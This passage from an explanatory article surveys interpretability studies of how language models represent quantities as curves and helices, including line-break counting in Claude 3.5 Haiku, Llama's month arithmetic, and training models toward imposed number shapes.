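These networks became richer in the sense that more properties they hadn't trained on could be read from them. Meng and colleagues didn't test whether similar integers or permutations had similar vectors. The extra information also didn't give the networks much new ability. When tested on unseen permutation properties without further training, the 16-task networks were right 17 per cent of the time, well below the 33 per cent they would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

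### Counting characters in a line

Researchers can most easily study whether a shape benefits a model when they understand the whole calculation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which is common in source code, old emails and court rulings. Because the model receives only tokens, it has to count the characters since the last line break, work out the line width from earlier lines, subtract to find the space left, and check whether the next word will fit.

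A linear probe recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model doesn't represent the count along a straight line. When the researchers averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 per cent of their variance. In the top three components, the curve looks like a helix.

The researchers deleted these six dimensions to find out whether the model uses them. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere. They also took a 42-character line that had no room for the next word, and replaced the part of the vectors that encoded the character count with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

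The curve makes subtraction easy. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model places a count of i characters at angle ωi on a circle and a line width of k at angle ωk. An attention head can turn the count by a fixed angle ωε before comparing the two. The dot product is then

cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width of the line. A model that stored each quantity as a single number could only multiply them. A line with 38 of its 40 characters used would give 1,520, and one with 75 of 150 used would give 11,250, so the product wouldn't reveal which line was nearly full.

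Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude that turn the curves in this way. A single head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the end. A later layer places the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

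They also explain why the curve bends so much. Giving each of 150 counts its own direction would use too many dimensions, while a straight line would either put neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish or make some vectors enormous. A rippling curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbours distinct without very long vectors. The ripples resemble the waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for months and years, because both come from keeping only the largest patterns in a table of similarities. But no token means "42 characters into the line", so a table of word pairs has no row for this attribute, and the model has to construct it.

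This is strong evidence that a model can use a shape in its computation. We learn less from it about how the model came to have the shape, since Gurnee and colleagues studied one finished model. Variety in line widths could plausibly matter. If every document had lines of 80 characters, a model could learn when to break them without representing the width. To handle text with many different widths, it would have to compare the length of the current line with whatever width the document uses. Training some small models on one width and others on many, with the same number of lines, would test this directly.

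### Following the curve

Another test is to push a model's representation from one value to another and watch the output. Goodfire did this with a small model of "mountain car", a simulation in which a car rolls in a valley. The model receives a picture and an action (accelerating left or right) and predicts the next picture. Its vectors for different positions of the car lie along a curve.

When the researchers moved a vector along the string, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions on the string, the picture became garbled on the way. Some straight paths crossed another part of the string, and the car jumped to the position represented there. The later parts of the model evidently work properly only on vectors close to the string.

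Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) reports more generally that steering along curves changes a model's behaviour more cleanly than adding a fixed direction does. Such results vary with the attribute being steered. A car's position is continuous, but Gupta and colleagues found that moving around the ring of weekdays made a language model's output change in jumps.

### Llama doesn't use the calendar

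Goodfire's *A geometric calculator inside a neural network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting the result to February. It does this instead of using the circle of months, even though the circle looks well suited to the task. The model uses the same mechanism for ordinary addition.

The mechanism uses circles, but they represent numbers and repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps instead of every 12. On the ten-step circle, 4 and 14 are at the same point, so the circle records the last digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had described language models as representing numbers either on a circle of this kind or along a straight line. A helix combines the two, since the position around it gives the last digit and the height gives the overall size.

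So a model can arrange the months in a clear circle yet do calendar arithmetic with a different set of circles. The month circle may still help it predict ordinary text. But finding an orderly shape, even one that seems ideal for a task, doesn't show that the model uses it for that task.

### Training the shape instead of the answer

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Llama's calendar arithmetic by correcting these number circles. The original model is always right when the month's number and the interval add up to 12 or less, but it gets 36.3 per cent of 1,074 questions right when the sums go up to 96.

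The researchers trained a small set of additional weights without ever penalizing a wrong answer. The penalty depended only on the internal vectors. For a number v and a circle that repeats every T steps, the target was the point

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T)),

turned and scaled to match the circle the model already had. They used T = 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both the month and the interval, and penalized the distance between each number's average vector and its target. They also controlled how widely the individual vectors spread around that average.

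They did the same for line breaks, this time using a helix as the target because Llama represents the character count on a curve much like Claude's. The next table compares this method with ordinary training on the correct answers.

| | Original model | Trained on answers | Trained on shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar questions answered correctly | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Average error in placing a line break, in characters | 13.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
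| Fit of the character counts to an ideal helix (R²) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

On the calendar questions, correcting the shape worked as well as correcting the answers, and on line breaks it was about two-thirds as effective. The training sets covered only sums up to 24 and lines up to 150 characters, half the maximum width in the test, so some of the improvement extended beyond the training range.

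Two further results complicate the idea that a cleaner shape makes a model calculate better. On line breaks, the model trained on answers did best, although its helix was hardly cleaner than the original model's. When Todd and colleagues inserted a trained model's improved circles into the original model, calendar accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. Inserting the improved helix lowered the line-break error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

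Training on the shape improved performance, but the corrected shape by itself explains very little of the improvement. The training must therefore have changed something else that the calculation needs. Inserting the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most did recover most of the calendar improvement.

### A helix when there are few sums to learn from

Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, imposed a helix on models' representations of numbers during pretraining. The training added to the usual penalty for poor predictions a second penalty for the distance between each number's representation and its assigned point on the helix. In a 53-million-parameter model whose training text contained little arithmetic, this raised accuracy on sums left out of training from 18 to 70 per cent.

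These figures are averages over the whole of training, so they partly measure how quickly a model learns. A model whose accuracy at addition jumped from 0 to 100 per cent after 30 per cent of training would average 70 per cent, while one that made the same jump after 82 per cent of training would average 18 per cent. In a test on a partly trained version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, the model reached 90 per cent accuracy about five times sooner with the helix. The helix gave a smaller advantage in final accuracy, which was 100 per cent with it and about 95 per cent without it.

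The benefit appeared at every size up to 1.07 billion parameters and grew with model size when the amount of data was fixed. The models lacked evidence about how to arrange the numbers. If the only problem were a shortage of capacity, larger models would probably have benefited less, since they have more room to learn a good layout.

Zhao also imposed shapes on six families of concepts at once, and accuracy rose on all six. But for five of them, the target positions encoded the answers to the test questions. Those five results show that models can learn facts supplied as positions, which is less surprising than learning to calculate from a helpful layout.

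*FoNE* takes a similar approach to the starting vectors. It calculates each number's vector from sine and cosine waves, using two dimensions per digit, instead of letting the network learn it. Networks given these vectors learned arithmetic more accurately and from much less data. Part of the advantage may come from treating each number as a single token, whereas many models split long numbers into pieces.

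### Can a shape replace missing data?

In arithmetic, imposing a helix on a network's representations of numbers can partly replace varied training data. Liu and colleagues showed that a network needs enough different sums to fix the position of every number. A helix supplies those positions in advance, so the training sums only have to teach the network how to use them. Zhao found that the shape had to suit the calculation and that it helped most while the model was still learning the task, so the gain is unlikely to come from just adding any extra penalty.

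Imposing a shape still requires knowing which shape to use. Researchers knew that a helix would suit numbers because they had found one in models trained on enormous amounts of text, and because they understand addition. Nobody could write down the right shape for most of what a language model learns.

These results also don't show that varied data normally works by creating the shape. Imposing a shape can help a model that has seen few examples, but that doesn't prove that models trained on varied data rely on a similar shape. Varied sums could instead improve a model's arithmetic through its later layers, with the helix as a by-product. The failure of Todd and colleagues' transplanted circles is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Zhao's main comparison also starts from a scarcity of arithmetic data, which reduces both the number of examples and their variety.

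One could train models on the same number of sums, drawn from either a small or a large part of the addition table, with and without imposing the helix. If variety helps because it leads models to form the helix, imposing it should help less when the sums are more varied. But imposing it would also help less if the varied data had left less room for improvement, so researchers would also have to measure the shape in the models trained without the imposed helix.

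Park's crossing task may offer a better test. No network learned the task when trained on it alone, but every network learned it when he added any one of the other tasks. He speculates that the other task supplies coordinates, which the network can use to tell whether two lines cross. If so, a network trained only on crossing should learn the task once researchers impose a map on its vectors for the cities. If it still failed, the second task would have to be helping in some other way.
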